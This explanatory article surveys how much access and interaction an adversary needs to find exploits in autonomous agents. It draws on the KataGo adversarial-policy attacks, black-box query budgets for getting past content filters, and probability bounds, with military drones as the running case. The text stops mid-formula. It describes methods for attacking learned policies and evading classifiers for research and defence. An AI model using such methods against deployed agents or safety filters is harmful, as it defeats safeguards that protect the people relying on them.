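# How much interaction an adversary needs to find exploits in autonomous agents

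## What an exploit is and how an adversary's access is measured

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a Go program, a self-driving car, or a drone that picks out a vehicle and steers into it. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. A trained policy can be excellent on average and still fail badly in some situations. An adversary, someone who wants to defeat the agent, therefore has reason to look for an exploit. An exploit is a repeatable way of acting that makes this one agent, the target, fail, even if the same behavior would not beat a competent opponent in general.

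Researchers have found exploits even in programs that play Go far better than any human, but only by playing very many games against a copy of the program. An army facing an enemy drone usually has no copy. It sees the drone briefly, learns little from each encounter and may lose a vehicle and its crew every time. How much this limited access protects the drone depends on how much interaction it takes to find an exploit.

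### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Nothing else does better against this player, so always playing paper is the best response to it. Perfect play is to pick each move at random with probability 1/3, and against perfect play every policy averages zero. Exploitability is the gap between the two results. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives a definition that amounts to

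$$\varepsilon(\pi) = v(\mathrm{BR}(\pi), \pi) - v^*$$

where $\pi$ is the target's policy, $v(\mathrm{BR}(\pi), \pi)$ is what a best response earns against it on average, and $v^*$ is what the same side would earn if both played perfectly. For the player who favours rock, that is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. An adversary doesn't need the whole 0.25. Playing paper somewhat more than a third of the time already makes a profit.

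Counting a target's moves can reveal some exploits but miss others. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds, against whom it seems sensible to play more paper. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a player who goes through rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. Each move is played a third of the time, as in perfect play, yet every move is predictable. Acting on a wrong picture of the target is also risky because, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes, a best response can itself be very exploitable. For example, an adversary who always plays paper loses every round to a target that has switched to scissors.

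In small games, exploitability can be computed exactly. *StratFormer* uses a test game with 936 information sets (situations that a player can tell apart) and computes a policy for it with an exploitability below one millionth. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, too many for an exact computation. Finding an exploit there shows that exploitability is at least as large as what the exploit gains, but a failed search shows very little about how exploitable the policy is.

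An exploit must do more than beat the target, since a stronger player can do that too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) look for cases where the adversary beats the target, the target beats ordinary opponents, and those opponents beat the adversary. Their adversary defeated KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, but lost to human amateurs. They also tracked computing time, because anyone can in principle beat a program by training a similar one for longer, which would reveal no particular weakness.

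This test matters for how much interaction an adversary needs because an exploit is knowledge about one target. The adversary has to get that knowledge from the target itself, from a copy, or from a system similar enough to share the flaw. It can improve its general skill without ever interacting with the target.

### The ladder of access

Take a drone that finds vehicles with a camera and attacks them. From most access to least, an adversary might stand on any of these rungs:

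1. It has the weights. It can then calculate how each change in the camera image shifts the network's output, and read the network's internal activity while it runs. Researchers call this white-box access. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) points out that developers generally have it and attackers generally don't.
2. It has gray-box access: it can run the drone's network on any image it likes and read the output, without seeing the weights. Wang and colleagues had this against KataGo, and anyone who can run a copy of the target has it too.
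3. It has black-box access with scores. It submits an image and gets back the answer together with the network's confidence, for example "vehicle, 83 percent".
4. It has black-box access with actions only. The drone attacks or it doesn't.
5. It can only watch. It sees what the drone does in situations that other people, or chance, have set up.
6. It has no contact at all before the attempt that counts.

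Papers use the same terms for different kinds of access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for everything between full knowledge and almost none, including an adversary who knows a network's design but not its weights. The narrower meaning, that the adversary can run the target on any input, is more useful for counting interactions because it specifies which queries the adversary can make.

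An attack described as "black-box" can still assume a lot of access to the target. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Gleave and colleagues, introduced policies trained to make one target fail through ordinary moves in a shared environment. These adversaries treated the target as a black box and needed less than 3 percent of the timesteps used to train it. That is a small share of a long training run, but the adversary could still practise against the target for as long as it wanted. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the black-box attacker cannot look inside the target but can practise in the target's environment, and builds a substitute policy to attack first. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that attacks on agents already in use typically assume broad knowledge that an attacker often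 can't get.

The fifth rung is also weaker than it sounds. To imitate a policy from recordings, an adversary needs pairs of observations and actions. Someone who films a drone from the ground can record its actions but has to guess what its camera captured.

What an adversary knows beforehand is separate from how much contact it has with the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the feedback the attacker gets, how much data it starts with, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They found hardly any work on attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Even among adversaries with the least access, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) distinguishes one who knows the training algorithm and the network's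 design from one who knows neither the algorithm nor its settings.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US military, tested how much a higher rung of access helps an attacker, using a simple image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time. An attacker with the weights cut that to 8 percent. An attacker who collected its own data and guessed the network's design wrongly still cut it to 18 percent. So an attacker with almost no inside knowledge could still do most of the damage, and the main difference was the work of gathering data and training a stand-in model. The researchers warn that results will vary from case to case. Making a classifier misread one small picture, which is a single decision, is also far from making an agent lose an encounter that involves hundreds of decisions.

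### Queries, engagements and computing time

Studies report the effort of finding exploits in units that don't convert into one another. A query is one input to the target and the answer it returns. An engagement is one encounter with the real target, from first contact to outcome (in a game or simulation, researchers call it an episode). Computing time is usually reported in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

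In a Go game where the target makes 120 moves, the adversary sees how the target responds to 120 positions. For most purposes, this is less useful than 120 queries on positions the adversary chooses, because each position in a game follows from the last and the adversary can't skip to the one it wants to test. But a game shows whether a whole plan works against a target that keeps responding, which separate queries may not show.

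An adversary can turn computing time into more queries only if it has a copy of the target, because no amount of computing produces new answers from the real one. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, base their theory on this separation between computing and queries. They treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the target's training data. They ask how few queries it needs to do half the damage it could do with complete knowledge. For some targets the number is still large, so computing can't fully replace queries. Computing should still be measured, because Suya and colleagues show that some attacks succeed considerably more often when attacks are given equal time instead of an equal number of steps.

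Even queries of one kind don't all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider someone trying to get forbidden images past a website's filter. An image that passes costs almost nothing. An image that the filter flags may cost the account. They write the total as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

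with $Q_{\text{total}}$ the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that set off the filter, $c_0$ the small price of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra price of being caught. It would be tempting to drop the first term, and Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, show why that goes wrong. An attack that trades flagged queries for harmless ones may make a million harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. On a site that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about ten violations, the hundred flagged queries use up 10 accounts. The million harmless ones use up around 400, if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit. And a defender may notice well before the attacker runs out of accounts: *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are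 plenty to raise suspicion.

### Finding, adapting and using an exploit

An adversary needs effort to find an exploit, to adapt it to the real target, and to carry it out each time. Adaptation may be needed because the target runs a newer version than the system on which the adversary searched, or uses a different sensor. Low effort at one of these steps is weak evidence of low effort at the others.

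In RAND's field experiment, for example, researchers designed printed patterns to stop an aerial camera system from recognising a Jeep. They had complete knowledge of the recognition models, which made finding the exploit about as easy as it can be. In digital tests, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero on all three models. On a real Jeep viewed from a drone, they worked only at some heights and stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at the distances used in military surveillance. They also calculate that even a pattern that worked 99 percent of the time would let the system correctly identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough to track it.

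The effort was split the opposite way in Go, where finding the exploit took a great deal of computing, but a human expert then learned it from game records and won without a computer's help.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary ways of hiding things are often cheaper than using an exploit and work better. Similarly, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that for an attacker who can already get into the computers, a conventional cyber attack on the AI system is often more practical than a mathematically designed input.

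### What changes on a battlefield

A failed attempt in a simulation uses a little electricity, but in a war the adversary can lose a vehicle or a crew, and may reveal what it was trying to do. Using decoys reduces these losses, but the adversary then learns how the target treats decoys, which may differ from how it treats real vehicles.

The adversary also can't see much of the result. If a drone flies past a vehicle, the pattern on the roof may have worked, or the drone may have had another target all along. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) gives an example in which an adversary can predict its target exactly but can't guarantee a gain, because it can't see what counts as success. The adversary is playing either rock-paper-scissors or its reverse, where wins and losses swap, and doesn't know which. In each round, the target plays paper if the adversary's previous move was rock,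 scissors if it was paper, and rock if it was scissors. The move that beats the target in one game loses in the other, so no way of playing guarantees an average payoff above zero.

No one can reset the situation, either. Many query-based attacks submit hundreds of slightly altered versions of an image to work out which direction of change helps. Outdoors, the light, the weather and the target's approach differ each time, and the side that is hiding doesn't choose the camera's angle or height.

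Finally, the target may change between attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that once a defender has noticed an attack, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and sending out a software update takes hours. Noticing the attack is slower and less predictable. A defender can also keep spare models and swap one in after a theft, although splitting the training data among them makes each one weaker. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports a warning from Ukraine's military that battlefield technology in the war with Russia changes within months. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes attack drones that now compare the ground with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*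 (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones from 50–60 percent to nearly 80 percent in a few months. Neither case involves an exploit against a learned policy, so they are evidence only about how long a target stays the same. They suggest that an adversary has limited time as well as a limited number of interactions, and that interactions with an older version may be of little use.

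Defenders are relying on these obstacles. The US Air Force will have to depend on cyber defences that deny adversaries access to its data and to queries, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Whether those defences are enough depends on how few engagements with the real target an adversary needs, and on how much computing, intelligence work and captured equipment it would need to keep the number that low.

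## Exploits found with a copy of the target: Go and other games

Go offers some of the fullest accounts of what it takes to find an exploit, because Wang and colleagues reported both the games and the computing they used to attack KataGo. They could run KataGo on their own machines as often as they liked, choose how strongly it played, and go back to older versions. Few adversaries in a war have all of that access, so it matters which parts of the attack relied on which kind.

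In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network that takes in a position, proposes moves and estimates who will win. KataGo can play a move straight from the network, or it can search first by running the network on positions that could follow. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond 128 visits.

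### How the attack works

The adversary is also a Go program, built like KataGo but with a much smaller network. KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained it only on its own moves from those games because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary needs only black-box access to play these games, because it uses nothing from KataGo except its moves. But KataGo has to stay the same throughout, since the exploits were quite specific to one version. One adversary kept training against the newest KataGo until it won almost every game, while its win rate against a version from early in KataGo's training fell to around 22 percent. If the target had changed every few thousand games, much of what the adversary learned would probably have stopped working before it could be used.

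The adversary also searches before each move, which requires predicting KataGo's replies. A program that plays against itself can predict replies with its own network, but the adversary's network had barely learned the game, and KataGo is a superhuman player. So whenever the search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's own network on that position and took the reply from its output. This step needs gray-box access because most positions in the search never come up in the actual game, so an adversary who could only play against KataGo would not see its replies to them.

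Such an adversary could train a second network to imitate KataGo, but it would need many examples. Earlier researchers used tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots, and Wang and colleagues expected imitating a Go program to take more.

Accurate predictions of the target's replies seem to matter most when the exploit is fragile. The network alone predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but these predictions underestimate KataGo's strength when it searches. One early exploit won only 15 percent of games against KataGo with 8 visits when the adversary predicted replies from the network alone. It won 88 percent when the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, which takes much more compute. A later, more robust exploit worked against KataGo with thousands of visits using predictions from the network alone.

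The last ingredient is a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary started from random weights, so against the newest KataGo it would have lost almost every game and learned little about which moves were better. It could still have learned something from lost games, because KataGo's training method also has the network predict such things as which player will own each point on the board. KataGo's developers have published its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues could start with a weak early version and move to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. For their second exploit, they went through eleven versions without search, then kept the newest one and raised its search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, usually requiring a 75 percent win rate before each step.

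This method requires more than gray-box access to the target. It also requires the target's earlier versions and a way to make the target play worse. No one outside the manufacturer can lower a drone's skill in flight, but an attacker may not need all of the earlier versions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked a hardened KataGo without using any of the versions between it and the original. They still started with the target limited to one visit per move, and with an adversary that had already trained on part of the original curriculum.

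### Two exploits and what they cost

The first exploit makes KataGo end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area counts for a player only if none of the opponent's stones border it. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few weak stones through the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture them, but it passes instead. The adversary passes too, and KataGo gets no points for most of its area. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo without search passed and lost 247 times. On average, one move before losing by 86 points, it predicted that it would win by about 134.

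Some observers attribute the exploit's success to a technicality, since human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. The exploit is also fragile. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but hardly any when KataGo searched with 32 visits. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost every game.

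They then repeated the attack against KataGo with that ban in place and found a different exploit, the cyclic exploit, which a human expert later learned from game records. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often reverses that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

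| | Games | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | 91,800 | 20.4 | 0.13% |
| Cyclic exploit | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 14% |
| KataGo's own training | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | |

Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's training higher, at 21,681 GPU-days, which brings the share for the cyclic exploit down to 10 percent.

The cyclic exploit took 11 times as many games as the passing exploit but 109 times as much computation. Most of the computation in this kind of attack goes into playing the games, and late in the curriculum KataGo was searching tens of thousands of positions for every move. An adversary who runs the copy has to supply all of that computation. An adversary who plays against the real target doesn't have to supply the target's share, but has to play the games in real time. At one game an hour, played one after another, 1.01 million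 games would take about 115 years.

The game count leaves out the questions that the adversary put to KataGo's network inside its search. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary 600 visits a move, and Tseng and colleagues note that roughly half of such visits call the target's network. The length of the games has to be an assumption. About a third of them were on the full board and the rest on smaller ones, so suppose that the adversary made 100 moves in an average game. Then

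$$1.01 \times 10^6 \text{ games} \times 100 \text{ moves} \times 300 \text{ queries} \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$$

or about 30 billion queries. This is an estimate, and a different guess about game length could halve or double it, but the order of magnitude should be about right. The same sum for the passing exploit gives about 3 billion. On these assumptions the adversary saw 100 of KataGo's actual moves in each game and read another 30,000 answers from its network. An adversary without a copy would get only the 100.

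More search gave KataGo little protection against the cyclic exploit. The adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search and 95.7 percent of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far stronger than any human. (Both figures are for KataGo with the passing ban. Without the ban, the adversary won 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits.) It won 82 percent at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million, each over 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware and are far more than the adversary faced in training.

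### What defences did to the price

After the exploits became known, KataGo's developer changed its training. From December 2022, a small share of training games, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the hardened versions, after which it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

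Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. For the first, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, with 18 percent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The second defence addressed a suggestion by KataGo's developer that its network, which evaluates the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule breaks down on large rings. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which lacks that bias towards small neighbourhoods.

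They attacked each defended program with freshly trained adversaries:

| Defended target | Target's visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
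| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the computing spent on any earlier adversary from which the new one started. The figure for the transformer is 467 percent because the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train, while its adversary started from the original cyclic adversary, which had already taken 2,223 GPU-days, and was then trained for about 409 more.

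Nearly all the new exploits were variations on the ring. The exception, in the first row, is what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and a group of the adversary's stones that had been dead comes back to life.

None of the defences made KataGo safe, but they did increase the compute needed to attack it. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary that attacked the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days in total and won 75 percent. It started from an adversary that Wang and colleagues had already trained, so only 293 of those GPU-days were new, which is less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo by then. For someone who already has a related exploit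 and a copy of the new version, adapting the exploit can therefore take much less compute than finding the original one.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the final KataGo from the arms race, without showing them the intermediate versions. Both won more than 80 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 or 5 percent at 4,096. The adversary that did well at high search had trained against the target through all nine rounds. This might mean that access to a system's development history helps an attacker a lot. The difference might also be luck. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search, and the researchers could not rule out that longer training would have done the same for these two.

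Over the nine rounds, attack used 5,114 GPU-days and defence only 282. Tseng and colleagues still see the balance as favouring attackers, since a new attack always succeeded in the end. For an adversary without a copy, the small amount of computing needed for defence looks more important. When KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new exploits to the training data in February 2024, one exploit's win rate fell from 65 percent to 3 percent and the other's from 91 percent to zero. A defender who has seen an exploit can close it with little computing. The adversary then has to search again, which takes more computing if it has a copy of the updated target and more engagements if it doesn't. Tseng and colleagues also suggest a defence that they did not test, in which the target keeps updating while an adversary is still searching. This would remove the fixed opponent that all these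 attacks depend on.

The newest network tested dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, so the win rates describe KataGo as it was then.

### Simulated robots and AlphaZero

The method has two forerunners that needed different amounts of access. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues used pairs of simulated humanoid robots competing against each other. Their adversaries only played episodes against a fixed target and never ran its network inside a search. That was enough for this easier problem, where an adversary can often win by causing small changes in what the target does and the targets were below human level. The results left open whether the robots were exploitable only because they weren't very good, so Wang and colleagues chose a superhuman target.

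Timbers, Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked a replica of DeepMind's program AlphaZero in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). Like Wang and colleagues, who were working at about the same time, they used the target's own policy to supply its replies during the adversary's search. Their adversary won 90 percent of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at a level between that of a strong professional and slightly above the best humans. Training the adversary took 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of the number used for AlphaZero, and ran on roughly 132 of Google's specialised AI chips.

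Timbers and colleagues also considered targets that reveal only their chosen action, not the probabilities behind it. The adversary can estimate those probabilities by querying the target many times in the same position and counting how often it chooses each action, or by training a network to approximate them. Either method might still find an exploit, though a weaker one. Repeated querying again requires being able to put the target in the same position at will.

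Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack, so the Go results are weak evidence about strong agents in other settings.

### Seeing only part of the scene

Unlike a Go player, who sees the whole board, the adversary in *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) sees only part of its environment, though it can still practise as much as it likes. The target is a team of simulated predators trained to chase prey around a flat arena, and the adversary controls the prey. The predators are slower than the prey, but they work together and see everything.

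The researchers limited the adversary's view in three ways. In some tests each predator dropped out of sight at random, in others the prey saw only predators within a certain distance, and in others a patch of forest hid whatever was inside it. Their method trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators, so three predators require four policies, and switches between them during the chase. Some of these situations are too rare to provide much training experience. In one test, all the predators were out of the prey's sight only 4 percent of the time. The method therefore lets each policy also train on experience from similar situations, such as those with one more or one fewer predator in view.

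Compared with its results against prey that moved by a simple fixed rule, the target's performance fell to between 52 and 59 percent, depending on the type of restriction. The adversary did well even when it couldn't see the predators. In one set-up with two prey and three predators, the predators made a catch in 63 percent of episodes when the adversary saw everything, 64 percent when it saw none of the predators, and about 90 percent against the simple prey.

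Part of the explanation is that the winning behaviour was not very subtle. The prey ran for the edge of the arena at full speed, in different directions, and stayed there while trying to get around any approaching predators. This seems to be an exploit of this particular target rather than just good play for a faster animal. When Ma and colleagues replaced the trained predators with ones that followed a simple rule, prey that behaved this way did worse than the simple prey. In one test, the predators caught them in 31 percent of episodes, compared with 26 percent for the simple prey.

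Training the adversary was also quick, taking 25 to 46 minutes on average, about 2 percent of the time needed to train the target. In this small environment, at least, limiting the adversary's view of the target gave little protection while the adversary could keep practising. It always learned how well it had done and could start again after each failure. Ma and colleagues list the need for repeated interaction as a limitation of their method and hope to relax it by learning from recorded data.

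Varying the target's policy helped more, though not reliably. Ma and colleagues gave the target a pool of policies to choose from, which made almost no difference when the adversary had practised against all of them. When it had practised against only a third of them, the attack was up to 43 percent less effective in some tests and up to 10 percent more effective in others.

### Why these figures are not a minimum

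None of these researchers tried to limit the number of games they played. With a copy of the target, a game takes only computing time. Wang and colleagues kept training well after the exploit worked. Their cyclic adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, and 94 percent after 1,206. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that level of search.

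Some of the compute was used inefficiently, which is normal in a first attempt. In one round of the arms race, Tseng and colleagues think they could have skipped 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days by starting the adversary against a weaker setting. Two of their cyclic adversaries started from the same earlier one and attacked successive versions of KataGo. One needed 1,098 further GPU-days and the other 293, and the one that needed less compute was also better at high search. The researchers attribute the difference to an overly long curriculum and to chance.

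A few exploits are so simple that an adversary could have found them without training or a copy of the target, by happening to try them on the right version. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves, and it won every game against a version of KataGo from early in training that used no search. Another program, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, won 45 percent of games against the newest version when KataGo played black without search. Neither program worked well once KataGo used even 4 visits of search.

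However, starting the adversary from KataGo's own network brought no improvement in 50 million training steps. Go players had also been using KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had used either exploit. A directed search can evidently find a weakness that a great deal of ordinary play against the target misses.

How much a search finds also depends on the method. This can be checked in poker, where researchers can calculate the best response to some simple opponents exactly. For an opponent that plays at random in a two-player form of Texas hold'em, the exact exploitability is 8,800 on the scale that poker researchers use. Timbers and colleagues' method found 7,960 of that, and an older method designed for poker found 5,690. Researchers have no exact figure for Go. The million games and 30 billion queries are what one method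 used to find one exploit in KataGo, and the people who ran it had no reason to keep either number low.

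## How many attempts are needed in principle

Simple probability gives rough estimates of how few attempts an adversary could need to find an exploit. The estimates range from about ten engagements to many millions, depending mostly on what the adversary already knows about the target.

### Trying things until one works

Suppose an adversary has a long list of tactics, a share $p$ of them would beat the target, and it has no idea which. One random pick fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ random picks all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the adversary accepts a probability $\delta$ of finding nothing, it needs

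$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. For a 95 percent chance of success, $\delta$ is 0.05. If 1 percent of the tactics work, the sum is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 299 attempts. If 10 percent work, it is 29. When $p$ is small, the answer is always close to $3/p$. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) has essentially the same formula for people who test an AI system for a rare fault, so a developer who samples at random needs as many attempts as an adversary does, though the developer's attempts are much cheaper.

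Crossing failed tactics off the list helps a little. With 1,000 tactics of which 10 work, it brings the 299 attempts down to 258.

Blind search is realistic only for simple exploits. If an exploit requires the right choice between two moves 20 times in a row, about one sequence in a million works, and the adversary needs about 3.1 million random attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. The Go adversaries avoided this problem because they also learned from games they lost. An adversary that learns only that it has lost another vehicle can't use its failures to guide its search in this way.

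### Telling a better tactic from a lucky one

That formula assumes that a success is unmistakable. In practice ordinary tactics also succeed now and then, and the adversary has to work out whether a new one is really better. Say the old tactic succeeds 10 percent of the time and the new one 30 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is (the power). The number of attempts with each tactic is then about

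$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{(0.3 - 0.1)^2} \approx 59$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two standards. Other versions of the formula give slightly more, so call it 60 attempts with each tactic and 120 in all. Small improvements are much harder to detect. Telling 10 percent from 15 percent takes about 680 attempts with each.

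An adversary can act on weaker evidence than a scientist needs, though. After only ten attempts with each tactic, the 30 percent tactic has an 81 percent chance of being ahead and a 7 percent chance of being behind, which is good enough for someone who has to choose one of them anyway. A very strong exploit also takes few attempts to detect. If ordinary tactics succeed one time in ten, the chance that one of them succeeds in three out of three attempts is one in a thousand.

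### Choosing among known possibilities

The adversary needs far fewer attempts if it has a list of what the target might be. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate tactics is right and each attempt gives a clear yes or no. Nine outcomes can form only 512 patterns, too few to single out one tactic in 1,000, while ten can form 1,024, so the adversary needs at least 10 attempts. In information theory terms, it needs about 10 bits and gets at most one per attempt.

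Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) prove in *Bits Leaked per Query* that the number of queries needed to attack a language model is at least roughly the number of bits the attacker needs, divided by the number each answer reveals. Noise reduces what each attempt reveals, so the adversary needs more of them. For an adversary that needs 10 bits, misreading one outcome in ten lowers the information per attempt from 1 bit to 0.53 and raises the minimum from 10 attempts to 19. Misreading three in ten raises it to 84.

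To succeed in 10 attempts, the adversary also has to rule out half of the remaining possibilities each time. If it tries the tactics one by one, each failure rules out only one, and it needs 950 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. To do better, it has to know in advance how the target would respond under each possibility. It might know this if, for example, it knew that a drone swarm always used one of a few standard formations.

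An adversary that knows which rules the target might be following can predict its moves with the halving algorithm, which Blum and Dutz apply to a repeated game in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*. The adversary lists the possible rules and, before each round, predicts the move given by most rules still on the list. Whenever that prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the adversary crosses them off. A list of 1,000 rules can shrink by half only nine times before one remains, so the adversary makes at most nine wrong predictions however long the game lasts.

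The limit applies to mistakes, not rounds. If the rules seldom disagree in the situations that come up, the adversary can predict well for a long time without learning which rule is right. The limit holds only if the true rule is on the list, the target does not act at random, and the adversary sees the target's moves correctly, because one misread move can remove the true rule. The list can also be too long for any computer to go through. With ten possible moves and an unknown table of payoffs, Blum and Dutz's method would make at most about 180 mistakes, but it would have to go through more than 10<sup>47</sup> payoff tables.

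As the reversed game of rock-paper-scissors showed, correct predictions may not be enough if the adversary can't see who is winning. In a six-move game that Blum and Dutz construct, an adversary with the wrong payoff table predicts every move correctly and expects to win every round, but ties a third of the rounds and loses the rest. Their solution is for the adversary to learn what beats what from the target's moves. If the target always plays the move that beats the adversary's last one, the adversary can play each of the $n$ moves once, note the replies, and win every round after round $n+1$. If the target instead counters whichever move the adversary has used least, the adversary wins from round $3n$ onwards. With ten moves, learning takes 11 rounds against the first target and 29 against the second.

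The adversary needs many more rounds when the target takes the whole history into account. If the target plays whatever move would have done best so far, the adversary can change its reply only by playing each new move more than twice as often as all earlier moves combined. With ten moves, this takes 29,525 rounds. A target that always plays the same move is even harder for this adversary to exploit, because its play reveals nothing about what beats it. All these results assume a deterministic target and a game in which every move beats at least one other move and loses to at least one other.

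### A target with no known structure

Without such a list, the adversary has to find out what the target does in each situation by counting. Suppose it wants to know how often a drone turns towards a decoy in one particular situation, to within 0.1 either way with 95 percent confidence. In the worst case the true frequency is one half, and the adversary needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

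observations. If ten yes-or-no features of the scene affect the drone's choice, there are 1,024 situations and the total is about 98,000 observations. Even this assumes that all situations come up equally often. The adversary has to watch about 9,600 decisions to see 96 in a situation that makes up 1 percent of them.

Counting actions gives the adversary a description of the target but not yet a way to beat it. For a target that never changes and reacts only to the current situation, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) notes that learning a best response is as easy as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The target is then just part of the environment. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the number of episodes this takes as about

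$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

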